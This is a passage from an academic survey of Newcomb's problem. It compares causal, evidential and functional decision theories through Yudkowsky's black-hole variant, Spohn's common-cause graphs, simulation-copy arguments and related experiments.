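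The time of the prediction matters on Greene's approach too. The experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopted could have helped put the million in the box. Comparing the winnings of such agents would test whatever produced the agents, which Greene does not count as a test of their rationality.

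## What it means to be a causal decision agent deep down

The dispute over switching at 8AM rests on the assumption that some people really decide by causal decision theory. Many say they would decide this way, but they could be wrong about themselves. Yudkowsky proposes testing this by putting something in box B that matters far more than a million dollars.

### The black hole

Yudkowsky imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which a black hole is hurtling toward Earth and will destroy you and everything you love. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor put a device that can deflect the black hole in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already left. Yudkowsky asks whether you are now tempted to do something irrational, perhaps because you treasure life on Earth more than your rationality. If so, he says, "then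 you never were a causal decision agent deep down", whatever philosophy you had adopted.

A thousand dollars is so trivial here that a causalist might leave it behind out of indifference. Yudkowsky therefore changes box A too. It now holds a weaker deflector with a 5% chance of working, while the one that may be in box B has a 99% chance. If the two devices work or fail independently, Earth's chances of survival are:

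| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | 99% | 0% |
| Take both boxes | 99.05% | 5% |

Taking both boxes is still better in each column, and the advantage is no longer trivial, since a 5% chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 400 million lives saved in expectation. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, as before, Earth survives 89.1% of the time when the chooser takes one box and 14.4% when the chooser takes both.

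### From temptation to "never were"

Yudkowsky doesn't spell out how he gets from the temptation to his conclusion. Here is one way to fill in the steps:

1. An agent that decides only by causal decision theory compares its options by their effects, and the contents of box B are not among those effects.
2. Making the contents of box B more valuable therefore gives the agent no reason to leave box A behind.
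3. So higher stakes would not tempt such an agent to take one box.
4. They do tempt you.
5. So you don't decide only by causal decision theory, and you didn't before you heard about the black hole either.

The second step holds only if the agent is certain that its choice doesn't influence box B. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its choice does influence the box, as strongly as the predictor's record suggests. It should then leave the $1,000 behind if it values Earth at more than about $1.25 trillion, and it should do so for a causal reason. Schmidtz and Wright also consider this kind of doubt a reason to take one box.

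The third step confuses feeling drawn to an option with choosing it. James Joyce, in a passage quoted in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, says that causalists can care about what an act is evidence for as well as what it brings about. He thinks this is why people feel "torn" in problems like Newcomb's. Causalists are committed only to basing their decisions on an act's effects. Someone who longs to take one box but takes both has still decided as the theory recommends.

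Yudkowsky uses a stricter standard. He calls an agent "causal to the core" if it has no intuition or motive that competes with causal decision theory, and he suggests such an agent might be a formal system. Anyone who is tempted to take only one box fails this standard, and most people who always take both boxes might fail it too.

The last step assumes that the temptation reveals something that was already there. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends two-boxing in versions of the problem that could happen, and stresses that people can reconsider the question after the prediction and reach a new conclusion. Neal rejects Wolfgang Spohn's view that thinking about the problem merely brings out an opinion you already held. If Neal is right, the black hole could turn a causal agent into a different kind of agent.

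Yudkowsky could answer that an agent's algorithm includes its responses to new arguments and examples, so an agent that would abandon causal decision theory because of the black hole example never had a purely causal algorithm. But by that standard, anyone who could be talked out of causal decision theory, even by a bad argument, is not a causal agent.

The same inference also applies to one-boxers. Suppose both boxes are transparent and you can see the 99% deflector in box B. By the reasoning that Yudkowsky applies to a visible thousand dollars, a reflectively consistent agent would still leave box A behind. That choice can no longer help to fill box B, and it lowers Earth's chance of survival from 99.05% to 99%, an expected loss of four million lives. Many committed one-boxers would be tempted to take box A too, but it would be hasty to conclude that they had been causal agents deep down.

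### The plea before the boxes

Yudkowsky next imagines a thoroughly causal decision agent who faces the problem on behalf of humanity and announces that he will take both boxes. A one-boxer who is watching pleads with him.

She says it would be better to have an algorithm that took only box B. He agrees that it would have been better to adopt one in advance, but says that changing his algorithm now would change nothing else. So far they disagree only about whether changing it now would help.

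She answers that only his belief that it is too late makes it too late. He concedes that if he falsely believed he could control the outcome, box B would always have been full. But he doesn't believe this, so the box has always been empty. His reply is fair to a point, since he can't adopt a belief he thinks false merely because having held it at 7AM would have been useful. But her argument doesn't require him to believe anything false, as Gloria takes only box B without any false belief.

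The one-boxer then asks the causal decision agent whether it would be better for Earth if he were the sort of agent who switches algorithms in the moment whenever it would be wise to switch in advance. He sadly agrees again, and regrets not considering the problem earlier. She thinks he could still turn out to be that sort of agent, because if he switches now, the predictor has very probably foreseen it. But he thinks the sort of agent he was at 7AM has already had its effect.

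Yudkowsky describes an agent of this kind taking both boxes "with a song in his heart", even when box A holds only ten dollars, because he thinks only ten dollars depend on the choice. This is unfair to the causalist. He has no reason to agonize over the choice, but he may care about Earth as much as anyone, and his choice is strong evidence that box B is empty, so he should be as frightened as the woman pleading with him.

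### Abby and the blind spot

To the one-boxer, this agent has a blind spot about anything done after the predictor has moved. Yudkowsky compares him with Abby, whose brain has a bug. Whenever she has exactly four options, she picks the one that comes first in the alphabet, and this feels like the only sensible choice. She might face these four lotteries:

| Lottery | Average winnings |
| --- | --- |
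| Eight percent chance of $100 | $8 |
| Fifty percent chance of $1,000 | $500 |
| Ninety percent chance of $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Ten percent chance of $10 | $1 |

Abby picks the first. Without the last lottery, she would have three options and would choose the one worth $9,000. Adding a lottery worth a dollar therefore costs her $8,992 on average.

Abby can discover the bug because it is inactive most of the time. If you ask her to choose between her present algorithm and the same algorithm without the alphabetical rule, she has two options and picks the better one. But if she lists four algorithms, the bug returns, and she may choose "an algorithm that chooses an eight percent chance of $100" because of its first letters. You could then ask her whether to reflect by comparing two algorithms at a time or four. She again has two options, so she can start to repair herself.

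The causal agent's supposed blind spot recurs for a different reason. At 8AM, the agent judges a switch of algorithm by its effects from then on, and none of them would put anything in box B. Adopting a way of reflecting according to which 8AM is not too late would also be an act at 8AM, so the agent judges it the same way and gets the same answer. The same reasoning applies at every higher level of reflection. The one-boxer can fix Abby's problem at any time by changing the number of options, but she can help the causal agent only before the predictor acts.

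Causalists will say that seeing no reason to switch is a blind spot only if there is a reason. Abby has such a reason, since she can still take the $9,000 lottery and, by her own standards, the number of options shouldn't matter. But by the causal agent's standards, it matters a great deal whether the predictor has finished. Someone who wants to mail a letter before the last pickup isn't overlooking anything when she sees no point in hurrying to the mailbox afterwards. The one-boxer thinks the timing is as irrelevant as the number of lotteries, but she has to prove this, and Abby's case doesn't prove it.

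The causalist also can't draw support from the agent's failure to find a reason. Abby finds nothing wrong either when she looks over her four algorithms. Elga (2020) makes fun of this kind of composure in a short play, *Newcomb University*. Professor Causey is showing a potential donor around the experimental causal decision-making lab when he stops to stick a finger in an electrical outlet. He says "Ouch!", assures her that there is no permanent damage, and continues the tour.

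A better test would use a principle that both sides accept. Yudkowsky suggests that a prudent agent shouldn't do worse because it has more options, and shouldn't pay to have fewer. Abby violates this principle, and so does a causal agent that pays at 6AM to lose the option of taking both boxes. But the extra lottery harms Abby only because of how she chooses, whereas the extra option harms the causal agent because of how someone else responds to it. McClennen's Column, who would pay to be unable to exploit Row, is in the same position as the causal agent, and few people would say that Column has a bug.

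Yudkowsky also warns against rejecting a theory because its advice seems absurd. How absurd a choice feels depends on the algorithm you already have, so if you trusted the feeling completely, you could never improve that algorithm. People do sometimes improve, because their intuitions conflict and some can correct others. For example, someone with the Allais preferences may give them up after seeing the pattern explained. Yudkowsky contrasts such people with an agent that always chooses alphabetically. It would prefer "alphabetical decision theory" to causal and evidential decision theory because its name comes first, and no argument could change its mind.

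The warning also applies to the black-hole case, which is persuasive largely because taking both boxes feels monstrous. Yudkowsky can reply that the horror is a response to the outcome, not the reasoning, since Earth is usually destroyed when the agent takes both boxes. But this repeats the argument from results, and a causalist who resisted that argument when the prize was money can resist it here.

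### What would identify a causal agent

Asking people which theory they accept identifies causalists, but a person can accept a theory without deciding by it. Yudkowsky says that teachers of decision theory encourage students who favor one box to unlearn that intuition, so some may have learned to endorse taking both boxes without fully losing the inclination to take one. In the forum post *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, someone trained as a natural scientist reports favoring one box but being unable to shake the feeling that this was irrational. That choice conflicts with the person's official views about causation.

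A single choice is weak evidence of what kind of agent someone is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports versions of Newcomb's problem in which an AI had supposedly predicted each participant's choice. One participant expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and took only box B to do the opposite. If the guess was right, box B was empty. Neither an evidential agent nor Gloria would recognize this as a reason to take one box.

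We can learn more about an agent's decision theory from its choices across several cases than from a single choice. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent would take both boxes there, so Schwarz concluded that few of these students were following evidential decision theory. He couldn't have told this from the opaque-box version alone, because evidential agents take one box in that version too.

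*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a different kind of test. Participants imagined being on a game show where they could take or refuse $1,000, and where a machine had already sent $1 million to their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. After choosing, they imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal agent that wants money should hope to learn that it refused the thousand, because it would then very probably be a millionaire. Yet of the 61 people who took the thousand in the second experiment, only 5 hoped to learn that they had refused it. Perhaps the other 56 were just standing by their choice, but most of them gave no sign of separating good news from good effects, the distinction causalists rely on.

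A third approach is to ask what people would do after careful reflection, or under great pressure. Asking which algorithm they would choose on reflection won't identify causal agents, because even a perfectly causal agent that cares about results would want to rewrite itself at 6AM. We have to ask what the agent would do at 8AM. Pressure can reveal motives that a classroom example doesn't bring out, but it can also make people act against their considered judgment, just as threats can produce false confessions.

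The most useful criterion combines these approaches. An agent is causal if it chooses as causal decision theory recommends in a wide range of cases, including ones with enormous stakes, and would stand by those choices when calm. The criterion must also consider the agent's beliefs about what causes what, since a causal agent that suspects its choice affects what is in the box may rightly take one box. By this criterion, someone who is tempted to take one box in the black-hole case but takes both is a causal agent. Someone is not a causal agent if they would take one box to save Earth, be certain that this had no effect on what was in the box, and approve of the choice years later, even if they had sincerely defended causal decision theory until then.

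### Weakness of will and belief in control

Causalists who are tempted to take one box may be suffering from weakness of will. They would then judge that taking both is best, but fear would tempt them to take only one. Yudkowsky asks what you would want someone else to do if they faced the problem on behalf of humanity. The question helps to distinguish weakness of will from a belief that taking one box is best, because your own weakness shouldn't affect the advice you give a stranger. A causalist with a weak will would tell the stranger to take both boxes, while perhaps hoping to hear that the stranger had taken one, since that would be wonderful news. Someone who would advise taking one box believes that it is the best choice.

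Another possibility is that people half believe they can control what is in the box. In a 1992 study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, a computer program supposedly made the predictions from an existing database, which made backward causation implausible. Even so, 26 of the 40 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as if they held a magical belief they wouldn't endorse if asked.

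The game-show experiments give this explanation some support. In the first, 84 of 99 participants refused the thousand, compared with only 31 of 92 in the second. The second version added a statement that the machine used information collected before the show. It also asked comprehension questions about outcomes in which the machine was wrong, whereas the first asked only about those in which it was right. The paper suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about the machine's possible errors weakens this habit. But the two experiments also recruited people through different websites, and each excluded more than two thirds of its recruits, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so these figures don't show how much each change mattered.

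Naito and Shirado's participants played for real money, with $1 in box A and either $3 or nothing in box B. They read in the instructions that nothing could now change what was in box B. In the second study, 45% took one box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, and 42% did so when they had chatted with the AI first. When a random generator had supposedly filled the box, 15% took one box.

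The participants' own estimates make it doubtful that this was evidential reasoning, although it looks like it. With these payoffs, an evidential agent takes one box only if it thinks the prediction is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave estimates similar to those who took both. Some individual estimates must have been above two thirds, but the average participant should have taken both boxes under either causal or evidential decision theory.

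Naito and Shirado also fitted statistical models to the choices. A mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fitted best, with a score of 713, where lower is better. Purely evidential reasoning scored 716, purely causal reasoning 729 and random choice 830. But each person chose only once, so the mixture could mean that each participant was influenced by both kinds of reasoning, or that some used one kind and the rest used the other.

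### Giving weight to both theories

Nozick came to think that a person could reasonably combine evidential and causal decision theory. According to *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, Nozick's 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality* holds that both theories have force and that the weight on each measures how much. Someone who combines them takes a weighted average of an option's evidential value and its causal value, with weight *w* on the evidential value and 1 − *w* on the causal value.

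In the usual problem, this average uses the same figures as Kment's, $799,000 in favor of one box and $1,000 against, so it favors taking one box when *w* is above 1/800, or 0.125%. Someone who is 99.8% causalist in this sense should take one box.

In the case with two deflectors, value can be measured by Earth's chance of survival:

- On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.891 and taking both is worth 0.144, so one box is ahead by 0.747.
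- On the causal calculation, with even odds that box B is full, taking one box is worth 0.495 and taking both is worth 0.520, so one box is behind by 0.025.

Now *w* has to be above about 3.3% for the average to favor taking one box. The exact figure depends on how likely the agent thinks box B is to be full. It is 0.7% for an agent sure of taking one box and 5.7% for an agent sure of taking both.

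| Box A | Box B, if full | Evidential weight needed to favor one box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.125% |
| $1,000 | A working deflector | Practically zero |
| A deflector with a 5% chance | A deflector with a 99% chance | About 3.3% |

The size of the stakes doesn't matter in itself. What matters is how much the evidential calculation puts at stake compared with the causal one. That ratio is 799 to 1 for the money and only about 30 to 1 for the two deflectors, because the weaker deflector gives the causal side something important to lose. A person whose evidential weight is fixed at 2% would take one box for money and, at even odds, both boxes for the deflectors. No fixed weight would lead anyone to do the opposite. (This assumes that each dollar is equally valuable. At even odds, the order would be reversed for someone who valued the million at less than about 38 times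 the thousand.)

Yet Yudkowsky expects the opposite pattern in a causalist who takes both boxes for money but wavers when Earth is at stake. He suggests that when the stakes are this high, people pay more attention to them and less to their prior notions of rationality. If he is right, people should be more willing to take one box in both black-hole cases than in the money case. If they instead have fixed weights, they should be more willing in the black-hole case where box A holds $1,000 and less willing in the one where it holds the weaker deflector.

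### Doubt about which theory is right

MacAskill and colleagues reinterpret the weights as degrees of confidence. They argue that if you think causal decision theory is probably correct but aren't certain, you should hedge by weighting each theory's verdict by your confidence in that theory. The arithmetic and the thresholds are the same as Nozick's. Someone 95% confident in causal decision theory would take one box in the money case and also, at even odds, in the case with two deflectors.

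One can still tell the two views apart using an example from MacAskill and colleagues, who imagine a book from the distant future that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5 to read. Someone who has lives to save and is unsure which theory is right should obviously buy it, but someone who thinks, as Nozick did, that both theories have force, and has settled on their weights, would learn nothing from it.

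Their case for hedging relies partly on two examples in which intuitions seem to follow the stakes. In one, box A holds a stick of gum, and box B may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Taking only box B seems right. In the other, box A holds a million doses, and box B, if full, holds another million doses and the gum. Taking both boxes seems right, although they say the evidential calculation still favors taking only box B, by the value of the gum.

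That last claim requires an almost perfect predictor. If a stick of gum is worth a millionth of a life, an evidential agent would take one box only if the predictor made fewer than one mistake in two trillion predictions. In the forum discussion *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem*, a reader similarly objects that lingering doubt about the predictor is enough to explain why people take both boxes. Doubt about the predictor explains the first example less easily, but lingering doubt about whether the choice influences the box would explain it.

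The same arithmetic applies to such causal doubt. If *w* is the agent's probability that its choice influences the box as strongly as the correlation suggests, a causal agent takes one box when *w* is above 0.125% in the money case and above about 3.3% in the deflector case. So three people could make identical choices in every opaque-box case, one because she gives both theories some weight, one because she is unsure which theory is right, and one because she is unsure what causes what. Only the third is a causal agent. When the boxes are transparent, all three take both boxes, so none of these explanations fits Schwarz's students.

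If you are unsure which theory is right, you may also be unsure how to hedge between theories, and then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, with no obvious place to stop. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether one ought to hedge at all. If someone instead acts on the theory they find most plausible, and that theory is causal, they will take both boxes however high the stakes.

They also argue that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory if hedging is correct, because a large universe probably contains many similar agents whose choices are evidence about one another. Suppose 27 other planets face the same black-hole problem, each has someone who is sure to choose as you do, and you care about all the planets equally. The evidential stakes become 28 times as large while the causal stakes stay the same, so the weight on evidential theory needed to favor taking one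 box falls just below the 0.125% needed in the money case. This would bring the weighted theory closer to Yudkowsky's prediction, though few people tempted by the black-hole case are likely to be thinking of other planets. But MacAskill (2016) had earlier argued, in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, that taking uncertainty about decision theory into account also yields new arguments for the causal approach.

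### Experiments on the size of the prize

An experiment could test these explanations by varying what is in the boxes. MacAskill and colleagues mention that they and some coauthors ran one, and that people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for the evidential theory than for the causal one. They don't describe the design or give any numbers. The direction of the effect fits a weighted average, but without knowing which payoffs changed, we can't tell whether it also fits Yudkowsky's explanation.

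No one seems to have published figures from an experiment of this kind. Naito and Shirado kept the payoffs at $1 and $3, and the game-show experiments kept them at an imaginary $1,000 and $1 million. Neal notes that only about a dollar was at stake in Shafir and Tversky's study. Comparing the studies doesn't help, because they also differ in wording, predictors and participants. For example, the two game-show experiments offered the same prizes, but the share of participants who gave up the smaller one fell from 85% in one to 34% in the other.

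A useful experiment would change the two payoffs separately. If box A goes from $1 to $10 and box B from $1,000 to $10,000, the ratio stays the same, and a person with a fixed weight has no reason to choose differently. More one-boxing would suggest that larger prizes draw attention to the results. If only box A's payoff rises, we would expect less one-boxing from a person with a fixed weight.

Neal argues that a real predictor could also be built today by sorting people into groups using biographical details and rough brain measurements, then predicting that each person will do what most of their group does. It would only have to do slightly better than a coin toss. But researchers would struggle to pay out millions and cannot put Earth in a box, so for the largest stakes they would still have to rely on what people say they would do.

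## Causal arguments for taking one box at the moment of choice

An agent that gives some weight to evidential reasoning may take one box at 8AM, but it is no longer purely causal. Some philosophers think that a purely causal agent can take one box too, even if it made no plans before the prediction. They agree that nothing the agent does at 8AM changes what happened at 7AM, but they argue that causalists are wrong about what the agent is choosing, or about where the agent is in the sequence of events.

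### The decision as a common cause

Wolfgang Spohn was an ardent two-boxer from 1976, but later found the causalists' excuse for ending up poor "self-pitying". *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causalists can keep their theory and take one box.

He starts from the usual causal graph of the problem, in which arrows stand for causal influence. One arrow runs from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money. No arrow connects the act with the prediction. No arrow points at the act either, because a deliberating agent treats its act as something to settle, not something to predict from its causes. Using this graph, an agent finds two-boxing worth $1,000 more. Spohn changes the graph in three steps:

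1. He adds the cause of the act. This is the agent's decision situation, the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph, because the agent's own deciding now appears in it.
2. He connects the decision situation with the prediction. The act and the prediction are strongly correlated and neither causes the other, so by a principle of Hans Reichenbach's they must have a common cause. Ellery Eells had placed this cause further back, in some unknown factor behind both the prediction and the decision situation. Spohn suggests that the decision situation is itself the common cause. One arrow runs from it to the act and another to the prediction.
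3. He removes the decision situation again, to get an ordinary graph that the agent can calculate with. To preserve the information that the act and the prediction had a common cause, he draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow" and denies that it stands for backward causation.

With the shadow arrow in place, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

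Spohn insists that this is not evidential decision theory. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would tell someone who has the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person who knew this would not want to smoke, and so wouldn't. Spohn lets a correlation bear on the choice only when the agent's own decision is the common cause behind it.

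The construction works best for the toxin puzzle, where the scholar asks the agent to form an intention to drink before midnight. The agent's decision situation that evening causes both the scholar's belief and the drinking at 8AM. Someone deciding then compares a million dollars and a day's illness with neither, so they decide to drink. Spohn's standard for having decided is strict and includes refusing to reconsider. By this standard, someone who expects to decide again later hasn't yet decided, though people do sometimes decide twice, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later no longer wants to.

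In Newcomb's problem, nobody asks the agent to decide before the prediction. If the agent first hears of the boxes at 8AM and its decision situation begins then, that situation can't have caused a prediction at 7AM, so the graph is wrong. Spohn replies that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold for years without ever considering it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

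The comparison doesn't help Spohn much. Someone who first thinks about polar bears in Africa at 8AM finds out what she already believed and has nothing to decide. If the agent likewise finds out that it was committed to one box, it has no choice left for a causal argument to guide. If it still has a choice, it makes that choice after the prediction. A lifelong causalist will presumably discover a commitment to two boxes, and Spohn gives this agent no causal reason to switch. He shows why it would be good to have been committed to one box by 7AM, which causalists already accept.

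The third step is also open to question. Theorists normally delete every arrow that points at an act before they use a causal graph to evaluate a decision. If Spohn had drawn the new arrow forward in time, from the prediction to the act, this rule would have removed it and two-boxing would again have been the better choice. He therefore stipulates that the arrow starts at the act, whatever the order of events. Otherwise, he says, the graph would keep the decision's later side effects and lose its earlier ones, although their timing makes no difference to the causal structure. A causalist can answer that the graph should leave out both kinds of side effect, since the act causes neither.

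Eells's argument for two-boxing also applies in Spohn's graph, as it does in Eells's own, because once the agent knows its own decision situation, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Spohn avoids this result by leaving the agent's knowledge of its own decision out of the final calculation. In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. He also arrives at one-boxing, in a way he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story, but an agent that relies on such knowledge is harder to call purely causal.

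### The agent as the predictor's copy

Another argument keeps causal decision theory but changes what the agent believes about itself. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of you facing the boxes at 7AM, and fills the real box B if the simulated copy takes only box B. A good enough copy can't tell that it is a copy. So when you seem to be facing the boxes at 8AM, you may be the copy at 7AM, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box B.

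In the graph, an arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of box B, and from there to the original's money. Another runs from the original's choice to the original's money. You are choosing an ordinary physical act, but you don't know which of the two choices is yours. Let *s* be the probability that you are the copy. Assume that you care about the original's money in either case, and that you treat the other one's choice as fixed. Then:

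- If you are the copy, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000.
- If you are the original, taking one box loses you $1,000.

One-boxing is better when *s* × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *s*) × 1,000, that is, when *s* is above 1 in 1,001. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) put its advantage at $499,500 when *s* = 0.5. This reasoning is entirely causal. The agent is in much the same position as the one in Bostrom's puzzle who doesn't know whether the predictor has moved. Neal points out that neither choice is better in every possible state, so a causal agent can no longer rely on dominance and has to calculate expected effects.

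The argument depends on an assumption about whose money matters. If you want money for yourself, an exact copy of you wants money for itself, so it gains nothing by filling a box that somebody else will open. The argument works for an agent whose aims concern a particular person, bank account or good cause.

A predictor that always ran a perfect copy of a deterministic agent would never be wrong about it. Cooper and colleagues model a less reliable predictor as one that runs a copy only some of the time. It could be right 90% of the time by running a copy in 80% of cases and tossing a coin to decide whether to fill the box in the rest. The probability that you are the copy, *s*, then depends on which side you take in a dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes up not knowing whether she has been awake before. "Halfers" keep the 80% chance that a copy exists and divide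 it equally between copy and original, so *s* is 40%. "Thirders" compare the expected number of copies, 0.8, with the one original, so *s* is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. Both figures are at least about 400 times the threshold.

The argument also applies to transparent boxes if the predictor tests its copy of you by showing it a full box B. Seeing the million then doesn't prove that you are the original, so a causal agent still has a causal reason to leave the thousand.

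Causalists can reply that few predictors work like this. A psychologist who reads faces or hands out questionnaires creates nothing that could wonder whether it is you, and if you know the predictor works that way, your *s* may well be below 1 in 1,001. Cooper and colleagues suggest you should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the view that only a thing's behavior matters to whether it might be you.

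They then ask how far the approach extends. They describe a predictor, or a twin, by a function that gives the probability of its doing something for each probability with which the agent would do it. They count a policy as acceptable if it is ratifiable for a causal agent. The best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff from a point of view before the problem starts. Their main results are:

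- If the predictor's behavior could result from running some number of copies and applying a rule to their choices, a causal agent with thirder beliefs finds the best policy acceptable.
- If the function is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, suitable beliefs exist even when no number of copies would reproduce it exactly.
- If the function is only continuous, models with more and more copies have acceptable policies that come as close as one likes to a best one.

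In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, one-boxing is the only acceptable policy, but other problems have several. Cooper and colleagues describe two sisters in a prisoner's dilemma, one of whom must choose twice and forgets her first choice. The other sister has three acceptable policies: to defect for certain, to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. The last is the best policy she could follow, and the second is the worst. So the theorems show only that a causal agent may follow the best policy, not that it will.

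The method can fail when a tiny change in the agent's probabilities causes a sudden jump in the predictor's behavior. For example, Nozick's original predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by a coin toss. It fills the box for an agent certain to take one box, but may leave it empty for an agent who is 99.99% likely to do so. No fixed number of copies, each choosing once, could reliably reveal the difference. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy acceptable. They count beliefs as reasonable if they give some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, and none to being something that can't exist.

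They also judge which policy is best by an evidential standard. That standard ranks one-boxing first even if the predictor read your DNA at birth, although they acknowledge that a causal agent would then plan to take both boxes. To follow the standard for causal reasons, you would have to think that you might be the forecast somebody made from your DNA. An agent that suspects it is a literal copy can base its suspicion on evidence about how the predictor works, but it is hard to see what could support the belief that you might be a forecast, apart from the attractive choices it leads to.

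### Choosing the output of a function

An agent that might be a copy influences either the prediction or the final choice, but not both. In functional decision theory, by contrast, the agent reasons as if it settled both at once. Yudkowsky and Soares describe deciding as computing a function that takes beliefs and aims as input and outputs a choice. An accurate predictor's model of the agent computes the same function, or nearly the same one.

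Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. In their terms, both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because if one owner had bought a green calculator, the other calculator would still be pink.

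Their functional agent, Fiona, uses a graph with the output of her decision function at the top. Arrows run from the output to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. Her act and the contents determine how much money she gets. To evaluate one-boxing, she sets the output to "one box" and follows every arrow, which gives an expected $900,000 in the standard timeline. Setting it to "both boxes" gives an expected $101,000.

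This graph has the same shape as Spohn's, but the output of a function, unlike a decision situation, doesn't begin at any time. For example, the sum of 6288 and 1048 did not become 7336 on a particular day. Fiona therefore doesn't need to have been committed by 7AM, and the main objection to Spohn doesn't apply to her.

She avoids it by relying on a dependence that isn't causal. Yudkowsky and Soares regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, and they present their theory as new, not as a version of the causalists'. Like the causalists' theory, it rejects acting for the sake of good news. In one of their cases, you have heard that your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor writes that it has sent this letter because exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay it $1,000, or you have termites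 and won't pay. An evidential agent pays, since paying would prove that the house has no termites. A causal agent refuses, and so does Fiona, because the presence of termites didn't depend on a prediction of what she would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against the causalist's habit of holding the prediction fixed. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, and the man in Damascus can pay $1 for a truly random coin. If he lets it choose the city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Without it he will certainly die, and he knows this. But a causal agent who has deliberated to equilibrium evaluates each city as if it already offered him about a 50% chance, so he doesn't think the coin is worth a dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares say his mistake is to imagine that a perfect predictor will fail on exactly this choice. The example is embarrassing for causalists, but it has less force in the standard timeline,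 where the predictor fails one time in ten and a two-boxer's hopes are at least possible.

The main objection to functional decision theory is that nobody has said clearly what subjunctive dependence is. A function has only one output for a given input. If Fiona's function outputs "one box", its outputting "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and call this their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. Asking what would happen if Fiona used a different function brings back the same problem, because she would have to imagine that predictors who studied her actual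 function had forecast something else.

Even if such suppositions make sense, Fiona must know what depends on her function. The predictor in the standard timeline foresees 90% of choices, but the description doesn't specify how. If it models her reasoning, she takes one box. But it might go by home town, because 90% of people from one town take one box and 90% of people from another take both. She then takes both boxes, because the correlation is like that between a gene and a habit. Many predictors would fall in between, using a rough theory of personality that captures part of how she thinks. Fiona should take one box if setting her output to "one box" raises the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but she has no general way to find out whether it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

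They also consider the objection that Fiona is deluded because she acts as if she could control a mathematical fact. They reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world is no better off, because it can perform only one act and must also imagine performing others. This is a fair answer about control, but the two agents still differ in what they can learn. A causal agent can find out by experiment what acts like its own bring about. MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theory has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how its followers could discover what they need to know.

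### Setting the act and setting the rule

MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised causal graphs represent an agent's decision rule separately from its act. This makes it possible to separate two ways in which functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory. A functional agent evaluates rules instead of acts, without first updating its beliefs on what it observes. It also uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one.

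The first change is enough for Newcomb's problem, because a rule can physically influence a predictor who examines it. The second matters for two copies of one program. Changing one copy's rule doesn't affect the other copy on the physical notion, but on the logical notion it changes how their shared code works and so affects both.

| What the agent imagines setting | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Two copies of one program |
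| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Takes the thousand |
| Its rule, with physical causation | One box | One box | Takes the thousand |
| Its rule, with logical causation | One box | One box | Sends the million |

The agent in the middle row considers only physical causes and still takes one box. But changing its rule can help fill box B only before the predictor examines the agent. If the agent evaluates the rules it can still adopt at 8AM, it takes both boxes. To get the result in the table, it has to evaluate a change to its 7AM rule that it can no longer make. It can do this without any mistake about causes, but it learns only which rule would have been good to have an hour ago, and it still needs a reason to act on that.

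MacDermott and colleagues would measure the effects of rules by running the usual randomized experiment but assigning agents rules instead of acts. The experiment can show an influence on the prediction only if the experimenter assigns the rules before the predictor examines the agents.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a similar comparison as the standard for judging decision theories. On this standard, the best theory is the one that would give people the highest average payoff if a policymaker got a whole population to decide by it, perhaps through education.

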